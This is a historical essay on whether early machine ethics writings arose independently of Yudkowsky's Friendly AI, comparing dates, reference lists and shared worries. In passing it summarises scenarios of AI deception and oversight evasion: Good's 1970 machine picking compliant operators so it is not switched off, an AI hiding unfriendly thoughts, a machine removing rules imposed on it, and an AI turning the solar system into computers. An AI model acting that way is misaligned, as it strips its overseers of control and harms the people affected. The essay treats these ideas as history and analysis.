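A program that can rewrite itself can also rewrite its goals. Yudkowsky wanted to leave an AI this ability but have it consider harmful changes to its goals undesirable, and he used Gandhi to explain why it might. Gandhi could have decided to become evil, but he judged that change by the values he already had. He cared about people and knew they would suffer if he became evil, so he chose not to.

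A Friendly AI would consider a proposed change in the same way. It would predict how it would act after the change and how that would affect people, then evaluate that outcome by its present goals. If the change would make it indifferent to human suffering, it would expect more suffering and reject the change.

But by this reasoning, an AI would keep bad goals as well as good ones. An AI that cared only about a factory's output would refuse a change that made it care about the workers, because the change would reduce output. Yudkowsky's design therefore also needs the AI to be uncertain about its goals. If it regards its present goal as its best estimate, it has a reason to accept a better one.

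The Gandhi example covers deliberate changes but not accidents. Yudkowsky wanted friendliness to survive programming errors and stray radiation that flips a bit in memory. He thought friendliness should be built so thoroughly into the AI's understanding of itself that the AI would restore any part that someone deleted. He also thought the AI should help the programmers add safeguards, since it would not want an accident to make it unfriendly by its current standards.

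Yudkowsky proposed testing the design with "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI simulates what it would have done if it had been slower, biased or badly informed, or had an instinct to kill. If it would have stayed friendly under all these conditions, it has a good margin of safety. These tests can help an honest AI find its weaknesses, but programmers cannot use them to determine whether the AI is honest. Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that an AI which tried to hide unfriendly thoughts would probably succeed.

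### Why not Asimov's laws?

Yudkowsky called Asimov's laws a "blatantly anthropomorphic literary device" and likened their use to building a starship with *Star Trek*'s warp drive. His technical objection was that an AI's decisions come from its thoughts, which programmers cannot specify line by line. His larger objection was that the laws are designed to control an unfriendly will, when the task is to create a friendly one. He wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

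Yudkowsky described what would happen if programmers tried to enforce a rule that the AI thought mistaken. Suppose they forbid it to deceive anyone, and it comes to think that this should not apply to surprise parties. They need a second rule to stop it from removing the first, and a third to stop it from thinking about the matter too clearly. Every gain in the AI's intelligence then threatens the rules. He called this the "Adversarial Swamp". His own design included rules in the form of ethical injunctions, but the AI was supposed to agree that it needed them.

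Yudkowsky thought that people wanted to restrain AIs because they imagined AIs as resentful humans. Selfishness, hatred of being ruled and the desire for status evolved in ancestors who competed for food and mates. He argued that such complex instincts would not appear in a program by themselves, any more than pizzas would grow on palm trees. Vinge had already suggested that a creature made from scratch might be more benign than one descended from predators.

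An AI can be dangerous without hating anyone. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The AI converts the solar system into computers to work on the problem, and everyone dies. This is Wiener's problem of the wrong purpose on a much larger scale.

Yudkowsky thought the danger of an AI taking wishes too literally was a weaker argument against AI than it seemed. In some old tales, a spirit deliberately twists a wish, while in others a golem misunderstands it and digs a ditch ten miles long because nobody told it to stop. People don't twist or misunderstand their own intentions in this way. Someone who decides to cross the street does not worry that he might pave it over instead. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to generate the wish itself, with the same background understanding a person has, so that there would be no order to misread.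 The AI would still need that background, and he admitted that learning it was probably harder, in absolute terms, than the structural problem he concentrated on.

### Hall's machines with consciences

J. Storrs Hall belongs partly to the history of machine ethics and partly to that of Friendly AI. In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) used the phrase "machine ethics" and complained that there had been virtually no research on it. He cited Vinge as well as Gips and the paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser. The essay also cites a magazine article dated 13 May 2000, so Hall finished it after that date. Unless he was still revising it in the autumn, he finished it at most a few months before Yudkowsky announced his subpaper.

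Hall expected computers to match and then exceed human intelligence, and warned that people would "all too soon be the lower-order creatures". He saw no point in programming machines to treat humans as a special case, because a machine more intelligent than its makers would find the loopholes or remove the instruction. He thought such a machine needed a general ethics that would be as valuable to machines as to people.

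Hall compared morality to language. Children are born able to learn a grammar, and he thought they were also born able to learn a moral code. The codes vary and compete. A rule against theft may keep a hungry man from eating, but a society whose members follow it can trade and store food. Over many generations, societies with useful rules grow and others copy them, even if nobody understands why the rules work. Hall therefore distrusted attempts to replace old codes with direct calculations of the general good, because people tend to adjust the rules to suit themselves.

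He thought that machines might eventually evolve consciences in the same way, but only after many societies of AIs had destroyed themselves. He preferred to build the consciences in, writing that "Building superhuman sociopaths is a blatantly stupid thing to do". He thought people had a duty to make machines morally better than themselves if they could, because such machines would take better care of everything people value.

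Hall's theory supports this hope less well than he thought. It explains why some codes help a society become large, rich and powerful, but such a code may be terrible for outsiders. A society of robots might prosper by treating other robots fairly while clearing humans off the land. Hall thought the advantages of trade and security encourage groups to include one another, but he allowed that competition for resources could outweigh those advantages. A superintelligent society might have little to gain from trading with humans.

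Hall also disagreed with Yudkowsky about the purpose of a conscience. In Hall's view, a conscience makes individuals follow rules even when this goes against their own interests. Yudkowsky denied that an AI would have selfish interests to overcome unless someone gave it some.

Hall's connections put him close to the singularitarians. He thanked three people for comments on a draft: Drexler; Robert Freitas, who wrote about the dangers of self-replicating nanomachines for the Foresight Institute; and Greg Burch, who wrote an essay on Extropian ethics. Foresight's web server hosted Hall's essay, and Yudkowsky's reading list recommended it as one of only two web pages specifically about Friendly AI. The other was a criticism of Hall by Peter Voss. Hall was writing for some of the same people as Yudkowsky, so his essay cannot count as work from outside that circle, even though he had read philosophers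 outside it.

### When did the singularitarian side begin?

The date of version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* is convenient for comparison because the text is complete and marked with a day and month, but it is late. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, traced his scenario to a one-page opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, ten years before the symposium. How many of the five machine ethics writings came first depends on the date chosen.

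| Possible start | Date | Machine ethics writings that came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge's piece in *Omni* | January 1983 | None |
| Vinge's symposium paper | March 1993 | Waldrop (1987) and Gips (1991 version) |
| "Staring into the Singularity" | November 1996 | Waldrop, Gips, Clarke, and Weld and Etzioni |
| Founding of the Singularity Institute | July 2000 | The same four, and possibly Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000) |
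| *Creating Friendly AI* 1.0 | June 2001 | All five |

Clarke's first part appeared about nine months after Vinge's symposium. Vinge's 1993 paper is a fairer starting point than anything Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 for the singularitarians' warning that built-in rules might fail to control a superhuman machine. But Vinge did not propose a way of giving a machine good values. The earliest date with much support for such a proposal is September 2000, when Yudkowsky told the Extropians what he was working on.

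## Evidence for and against an independent origin

Dates alone can't show that machine ethics and Friendly AI had separate origins. Someone who says they did may be claiming any of these things:

- The five machine ethics writings came before the singularitarian ones.
- Their authors did not draw on singularitarians.
- Friendly AI did not draw on the five writings.
- Both sides had the same worry.

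Whether the machine ethics writings were independent of Friendly AI, whether they came first, and whether they shared its worries are separate questions that need separate evidence. Two people can reach an idea separately in either order, so independence does not require the machine ethics writings to have come first. But their independence would be much less interesting if machine ethics and Friendly AI were responses to different worries.

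### The five writings compared

| Writing | First presented | Author's profession | Venue | Motive | Machine imagined | Harm feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldrop | 1987 | Science journalist | Book, with an excerpt in *AI Magazine* | To choose machines' values deliberately and understand our own | Increasingly intelligent computers and robots | Values that nobody chose on purpose |
| Gips | May 1991 | Computer scientist | Small workshop in Florida | To make robots behave well and to understand ethics better | Mobile robots | Bad conduct by obedient robots, and good intentions that go wrong |
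| Clarke | December 1993 | Information-systems scholar | *IEEE Computer* | To find out whether rules can control real machines | Semi-autonomous machines, including some already in use | Loss of control, outdated values, robot paternalism |
| Weld and Etzioni | 1994 | Computer scientists | AAAI conference | To make software agents safe enough for people to accept | Softbots and robots that plan | Damage done while carrying out an order |
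| Allen, Varner and Zinser | 2000 | Philosophers | Journal on AI theory and experiment | To find out what a machine would need to act morally | Machines that work without supervision | Harm by machines that cannot take it into account |

The authors' professions and motives vary a good deal, as one would expect if they had come to the subject separately. The venues vary less. AAAI published *AI Magazine*, ran the conference where Weld and Etzioni spoke, and jointly published the book containing Gips's expanded paper, so its members could easily have come across three of the five writings.

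### Who came first

Four of the five writings came before anything by Yudkowsky, but some authors preceded both him and the five writings. Luke Muehlhauser, who became head of the Singularity Institute in 2011, collected many of these earlier authors in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. It begins in 1863 with Samuel Butler, who feared that machines would replace people and wanted every machine destroyed.

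Good wrote the most important entries for this question. In 1959, he wrote that machines designing better machines might bring either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that "the important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings." In 1970, he answered the suggestion that people could switch off the power if an ultraintelligent machine tried to take over. He argued that the machine could recommend older men as its operators, because they would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people had to watch the machine's motivation.

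I. J. Good made much of Yudkowsky's case for building a machine that wants to be friendly three decades before *Creating Friendly AI*. He did not say how to give a machine the right aim, but he said before either Waldrop or Yudkowsky that it needed one.

The five authors have a better claim to have been early in asking how to build ethics into the machines of their own day. They were not the first to ask whether a robot could be moral, since LaChat had asked this in 1986 and Muehlhauser's timeline cites a 1974 article by Versenyi called "Can Robots Be Moral?"

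Some of the singularitarian record is also missing. The Extropians mailing list started in 1991, and its subscribers agreed to keep the early discussions private. Muehlhauser said the private period ended in 1998, but a reader found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the archive, and Muehlhauser admitted he had probably got the year wrong. Someone on the list may have proposed a way of giving machines good values before Clarke or Weld and Etzioni wrote. Only Waldrop clearly wrote before the list began.

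### What the five authors had read

The list was private, so outsiders are less likely to have learned anything from it. The papers' references also suggest an independent origin. Gips, Clarke, and Weld and Etzioni do not cite any singularitarians, Waldrop, or one another. Gips could not have cited Clarke in 1991, but he did not cite him in later versions of his paper either.

These authors seem to have worked apart from one another as well as from the singularitarians. If Weld and Etzioni had missed an article on Asimov's laws in a leading computing magazine a few months earlier, they could easily have missed a paper from a NASA symposium. But they may have known of such essays and thought a technical paper did not need to cite them, in which case Vinge's absence from their reference list is weaker evidence of independence.

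The weight of a missing citation depends on how reliably an author cites sources. In an example with invented figures, there is a one in four chance that an author drew on singularitarians. If authors who did so would cite them 80% of the time, a reference list that omits them reduces the chance to about 6%. If they would cite them only 40% of the time, the chance is still about 17%. Clarke listed dozens of Asimov's works, so he seems to have usually cited what he used.

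Waldrop's article names Asimov and Carbonell. One possible link to Vinge is Marvin Minsky, who wrote an afterword to Vinge's *True Names*. Waldrop and Minsky were both experts at Asimov's 1984 seminar on AI, and *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, from LessWrong, dates the afterword to 1 October of that year. The afterword warned that a slight accident of careless design could lead powerful enough machines to put their goals ahead of ours. Muehlhauser and Helm quote this warning in a paper on the singularity and machine ethics.

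Waldrop could have heard something similar from Minsky at the seminar. But when he described the seminar to AI researchers soon afterwards, he talked about jobs, privacy and rigid bureaucracies. His 1987 argument does not require machines with goals of their own, and nothing he wrote depends on his having heard such an idea from Minsky.

The best evidence of where Allen, Varner and Zinser got their topic is Allen's own account, in which an unnamed AI researcher suggested it. We don't know where the researcher got the idea.

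Allen later traced the field's ancestry in *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), which goes from Asimov's stories to Danielson's virtual games and then to work presented in 2005. Danielson had built on Gauthier's philosophy and on research into the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither of which came from the singularitarians. Allen and his co-authors probably did not get the problem from the singularitarians either, though this evidence is less direct than a reference list.

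### What Friendly AI took from machine ethics

One piece of evidence against an independent origin is that *Creating Friendly AI* recommends Hall's "Ethics for Machines", which cites two of the five writings, one by Gips and one by Allen, Varner and Zinser. Anyone who followed Yudkowsky's recommendation and looked at Hall's references would have found both.

We don't know whether Yudkowsky followed them up. The appendix to his book-length text has separate reading lists for background nonfiction, web pages about Friendly AI, fiction with relevant plots, and films. Hall's essay is on the web list. Gips's absence is not surprising, because printed papers would not have belonged on that list.

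Drexler commented on a draft of Hall's essay in 2000. The following year, he praised the Singularity Institute for beginning to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future". Endorsements tend to be generous, but Drexler apparently did not think that Hall, or the writers Hall cited, had already dealt with the problem.

Differences between the designs support an independent origin. Yudkowsky's main ideas were that an AI should treat its goals as possibly mistaken and should want to preserve its friendliness while rewriting itself. Neither idea appears in Gips's weighted sum or Weld and Etzioni's constraints. By his own account, Yudkowsky became a singularitarian on reading a passage by Vinge in *True Names and Other Dangers*. A discussion of Vinge's 1993 paper later prompted him to start "Coding a Transhuman AI", which grew into *Creating Friendly AI*.

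Friendly AI therefore probably did not develop out of the five writings, but it would be wrong to say that Yudkowsky had no contact with machine ethics before June 2001. That judgment depends largely on whether Hall counts as a machine ethicist. *FAI FAQ draft*, a history of Friendly AI posted on LessWrong in about 2011, lists him as one. If that is right, Yudkowsky recommended a work of machine ethics in his own book.

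The two groups continued to pay each other little attention. According to the draft, Friendly AI researchers "do not regularly cite the machine ethics literature". A reader suggested adding that this was because machine ethicists mostly wanted to attach a separate ethical module to an AI that was not otherwise friendly, whereas Friendly AI researchers wanted ethics to be a dynamic part of the whole system. This explanation is unfair to Weld and Etzioni, whose planner checks for harm as it builds each plan, but it describes Gips better, since he treated evaluation as a separate "ethical" component.

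Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who did much to organise the field of machine ethics in the 2000s, did not cite Yudkowsky, Vinge or Good when they introduced it to AI researchers in 2007. They did cite Bill Joy's 2000 essay on dangerous technologies, and suggested that machine ethics was a more realistic response than Joy's proposal to give such technologies up. Machine ethicists plainly knew by then about the larger fears surrounding these technologies, even if they had not learned about them from Yudkowsky.

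### How similar were the worries?

Yudkowsky described the stakes as "simply, the future of humanity". None of the five writings contains a similar claim. Clarke looked for practical, legal and ethical matters that might affect information technologists in the short or medium term. Gips worried that robot saints might do harm, but did not suggest that they would kill everyone. The closest the five come to a machine takeover is Clarke's discussion of the robots in Asimov's later novels, but he made no forecast.

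Allen was more explicit in 2006, when he and his colleagues denied that advanced robots would enslave or exterminate people and declared that "we're not futurists". Their main example was a driverless train that has to choose between hitting five workers and hitting a child. In another example, a computer blocked Allen's credit card after he had driven from Texas to California without using it, and he had to telephone the company before he could buy petrol. They admitted that this was no moral disaster, but asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused someone a life-saving operation.

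An author who did not write about superintelligence may still have thought about it. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson said that he and Susan Anderson had deliberately limited their research to immediate, practical concerns. Most people at the time regarded machine ethics as science fiction, and the Andersons hoped to convince some of them that it was needed. He added that if superintelligence arrived before people had given much thought to how it should behave towards them, they would probably have little say in the matter.

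This policy dates from the 2000s, and there is no evidence that Gips or Clarke had a similar one. Weld and Etzioni named their paper after Asimov's First Law, so they were not very worried about avoiding science fiction. Still, the Andersons had broader concerns than they chose to publish, and the same may be true of some earlier authors.

The earlier writings and Friendly AI also overlapped in subject. Yudkowsky's definition of Friendly AI covers every system at least advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He wrote that the same perfect Friendly AI should behave well whether it was directing traffic or running a solar system. On a generous reading, a softbot that plans how to free disk space falls just within the definition.

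The softbot that deletes a user's only copy of his documents and Yudkowsky's AI that destroys the solar system to solve a mathematical problem both achieve their goals in ways that nobody wanted. The remedies differ because the stakes differ. A user whose softbot deletes a file can add a constraint before giving the next order. Yudkowsky thought there might be no chance to give another order, so ideally he wanted an AI that would act well even if all its programmers had misunderstood what was right.

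Both sides can therefore be said to have worried that a machine might do harm while doing what it was told. They did not share the worry that machines might end the human race, so citing the early machine ethics writings as independent support for that worry would overstate the evidence.

### Shared sources

Even the narrower agreement may come from common reading, in which case it would not be evidence of independent discovery.

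Asimov is the obvious common source. Waldrop, Gips, Clarke, and Weld and Etzioni all start from his laws, and Yudkowsky discusses them too. Several of these writers rejected the laws, but this is weak evidence of independent judgement, because anyone who read Asimov's stories carefully was likely to reach the same conclusion.

Other science fiction writers besides Asimov warned about obedient machines. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), which Muehlhauser includes in his timeline, machines built to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. A reader of the Friendly AI draft recalled a 1953 story by Stanislaw Lem in which the people of a planet ask for a machine that will bring perfect order without commanding anyone. The machine turns them all into attractive geometrical shapes and arranges them on lawns. By the 1990s,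 few people interested in AI could have avoided every story of this kind.

The objection is weaker for Wiener and Good. Vinge quoted Good at length, so Good certainly influenced the singularitarian side. But Gips, Clarke, and Weld and Etzioni list neither Good nor Wiener in their references. They may have picked up the ideas indirectly, through science fiction or conversation, but there is no sign that they had read either writer.

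Unconnected work can also look connected because it draws on the same older philosophy. The Andersons developed a program that multiplied the intensity, duration and probability of each person's pleasure, then added up the results. This is close to Gips's sum, but it includes the probabilities he left out. The Andersons did not list Gips among their sources in 2007, and they could have taken the basic idea from Bentham. Gips's robot resembles Yudkowsky's AI much less, so that resemblance is even weaker evidence that one influenced the other.

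Asimov's influence explains only part of what the five authors did. He supplied a problem and many examples of failure, but Gips took his alternatives from moral philosophy, and Weld and Etzioni took theirs from research on planning. Common reading can explain why so many people asked the question, but it explains less about their answers, which were mostly different.

### The search for forerunners

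A further difficulty is that these five writings stand out today partly because later readers went looking for early discussions of moral machines. AI researchers published thousands of papers between 1987 and 2000, so a determined search would find a few on almost any subject. The five examples show that some people had the idea, but not that it was common or that AI researchers took it seriously.

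When a LessWrong reader questioned whether the timeline was worth the effort, Muehlhauser replied that the history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help estimate how often people reached conclusions about AI risk independently. He had also hoped to find a good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere, but he found none.

Muehlhauser was therefore looking for precursors of ideas he already held, and people who search this way tend to notice agreement. Another reader accused him of making a "cherry picked set" by leaving out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked for examples of people who criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion before 1993. The reader answered that people don't explicitly criticise an idea until it becomes popular. If so, even an honest search of the older literature will find too few opponents.

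Selection can also hide evidence of independence. Few people today would know about the system that Adams-Webber and Ford described in Florida if Gips had not praised their paper. Other early proposals may have disappeared because nobody wrote about the meetings where people presented them.

The dates and reference lists do not depend on who found the papers. The way the papers were selected mainly weakens the argument that five separate authors must have been responding to a widespread concern.

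### How machine ethics became a field

The field that developed after 2000 did not begin with the five writings either. The Andersons say they conceived of machine ethics "at the turn of the century", and their interviewers in 2021 called them its originators. Their first paper on it, written with Chris Armen, appeared at a AAAI workshop in San Jose in 2004. In 2005, the three organised the AAAI symposium that publicly gave the field its name.

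Taken literally, the claim to have conceived machine ethics is too strong, because Waldrop had called for a theory of it by name in 1987 and Hall used the phrase in 2000. But the Andersons may well have reached the idea without knowing of these earlier uses. Their 2007 article in *AI Magazine* described machine ethics as a newly emerging field. They did not cite Gips, Roger Clarke or Waldrop, whose article the same magazine had published twenty years before. They did cite Allen, Varner and Zinser, and planned to use a version of those three authors' moral Turing test in which the machine's answer would be compared with a trained ethicist's.

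If the Andersons did not know Waldrop's article, their work is a good example of how easily people can reach the same idea independently, even within one association. Their independence would also count against treating the early writings as a tradition. Of the five early writings, only the 2000 article clearly influenced the Andersons' first work.

The 2005 symposium covered many of the topics that Gips had surveyed. According to Allen and colleagues, its contributions included a program that learned to apply prima facie duties to informed consent, an attempt to mechanise the logic of obligation, a neural network that evaluated ethical decisions, and a tool for analysing rules through cases. Gips had considered duties, rules and networks in 1991, but he had not built systems based on any of them.

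Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) surveyed the field at book length. The Andersons' Cambridge anthology followed in 2011 and opened its section on approaches to machine ethics with Gips's paper, then Clarke's. The editors gave the papers this position twenty years after they appeared, and readers who came to the subject through the anthology would naturally take them as its first steps. The section's fourteen chapters do not include Weld and Etzioni's paper, although its method was more fully worked out than Gips's.

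Machine ethicists knew Clarke's work by 2021, when Susan Anderson cited his analysis in an interview to explain why she rejected Asimov's laws. Her main objection was that the laws put one duty permanently above the others, whereas she preferred Ross's prima facie duties.

### Later contact between the two groups

The anthology also brought the two groups closer together. Hall's chapter was titled "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines", which could also have been the title of a Singularity Institute paper.

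Allen was less welcoming in *The Future of Moral Machines* (December 2011), where he wrote that he was "skeptical about the Singularity". He thought singularitarians assumed too much, including that intelligence is basically computation, and he thought "friendly A.I." would require considerable scientific progress. He described the optimists among the singularitarians as believing that superhuman machines would be essentially friendly to people.

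Yudkowsky agreed with Allen that friendliness would take a great deal of work, but they disagreed about whether to plan for machines far more intelligent than people. In a discussion below the essay, Allen said he had tried hard to avoid offering "a science fiction hope", and he defended work on something more limited than full moral agency.

The Singularity Institute was meanwhile becoming more interested in machine ethics. Muehlhauser posted a long passage from Waldrop's article on LessWrong, including the comparison of a computer to a Martian. He later recommended that machine ethicists adopt the "security mindset", the security expert Bruce Schneier's term for imagining how a system could fail instead of how it will work. Clarke had examined Asimov's laws in much the same way in 1993.

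Muehlhauser and Helm also reported that people tend to associate intelligence with qualities such as care and honesty. This helps explain the optimism that Allen criticised. Someone who expects clever people to be reliable may expect the same of a clever machine, without noticing that a machine could be clever but unreliable.

All of this contact came at least ten years after the writings in question, so it cannot be used to determine whether the two groups began separately. It does make later evidence less useful, because once singularitarians were quoting Waldrop and machine ethicists were discussing friendly AI, a new author who combined the two could have learned to do so from either group.

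### Where the histories put these writings

Muehlhauser's timeline covers new ideas about AI as a potential catastrophe up to 1993, ending with Vinge's argument against confinement. It leaves out Waldrop's article, although Muehlhauser had it, and Gips's 1991 workshop paper. Neither contains such an idea, so their omission does not mean that he thought them unimportant.

The LessWrong bibliography, *AI risk bibliography draft*, goes further and shows the same pattern. It lists eight works from 1987 to 2000, by Hans Moravec (twice), Daniel Crevier, Vinge, Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom, Kevin Warwick and Joy, followed by *Creating Friendly AI*. It includes none of the five machine ethics writings.

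Some later accounts centre on a few well-known people. *Timeline of AI safety*, as of May 2026, describes the period from 1950 to 2000 as one of scientific speculation and fiction, and names Good, Vinge and Joy. Its next period starts in 2000, the year Yudkowsky and his colleagues founded the Singularity Institute. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a book chapter on the history of AI existential safety, credits Good's 1965 paper with the first statement of the intelligence explosion. Good had already described the process in his 1959 report, so short accounts can omit earlier work even by famous authors.

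Muehlhauser wrote that the ideas had not appeared all at once "in the minds of a Few Great Men", but had changed gradually as they passed from one mind to another. This describes the line from Good to Vinge to Yudkowsky well, but it fits the machine ethics writings less closely, because their authors seem to have passed few ideas to one another.

*History of AI Risk Thought*, on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, summarizes Muehlhauser's series. It mentions machine ethics in connection with Good's 1982 paper. Because it relies on Muehlhauser, its agreement with him is not independent evidence of who mattered.

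Other accounts trace AI safety to several sources. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, which was on a personal website in May 2026, includes Wiener, Good, system-safety engineering and philosophy. It credits Leveson with showing that safety is a property of a whole system, not of any single component. Its chart ends in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Weld and Etzioni would fit easily into this version of the history. They cited Leveson's earlier survey of software safety, and *Concrete Problems* cited them, but the chart goes from Leveson to later writing on superintelligence without mentioning them. Their paper about deleted files could reasonably be left out of a history of catastrophic risk, but not out of a general history of AI safety, because they had worked out a method for stopping an AI system from doing harm.
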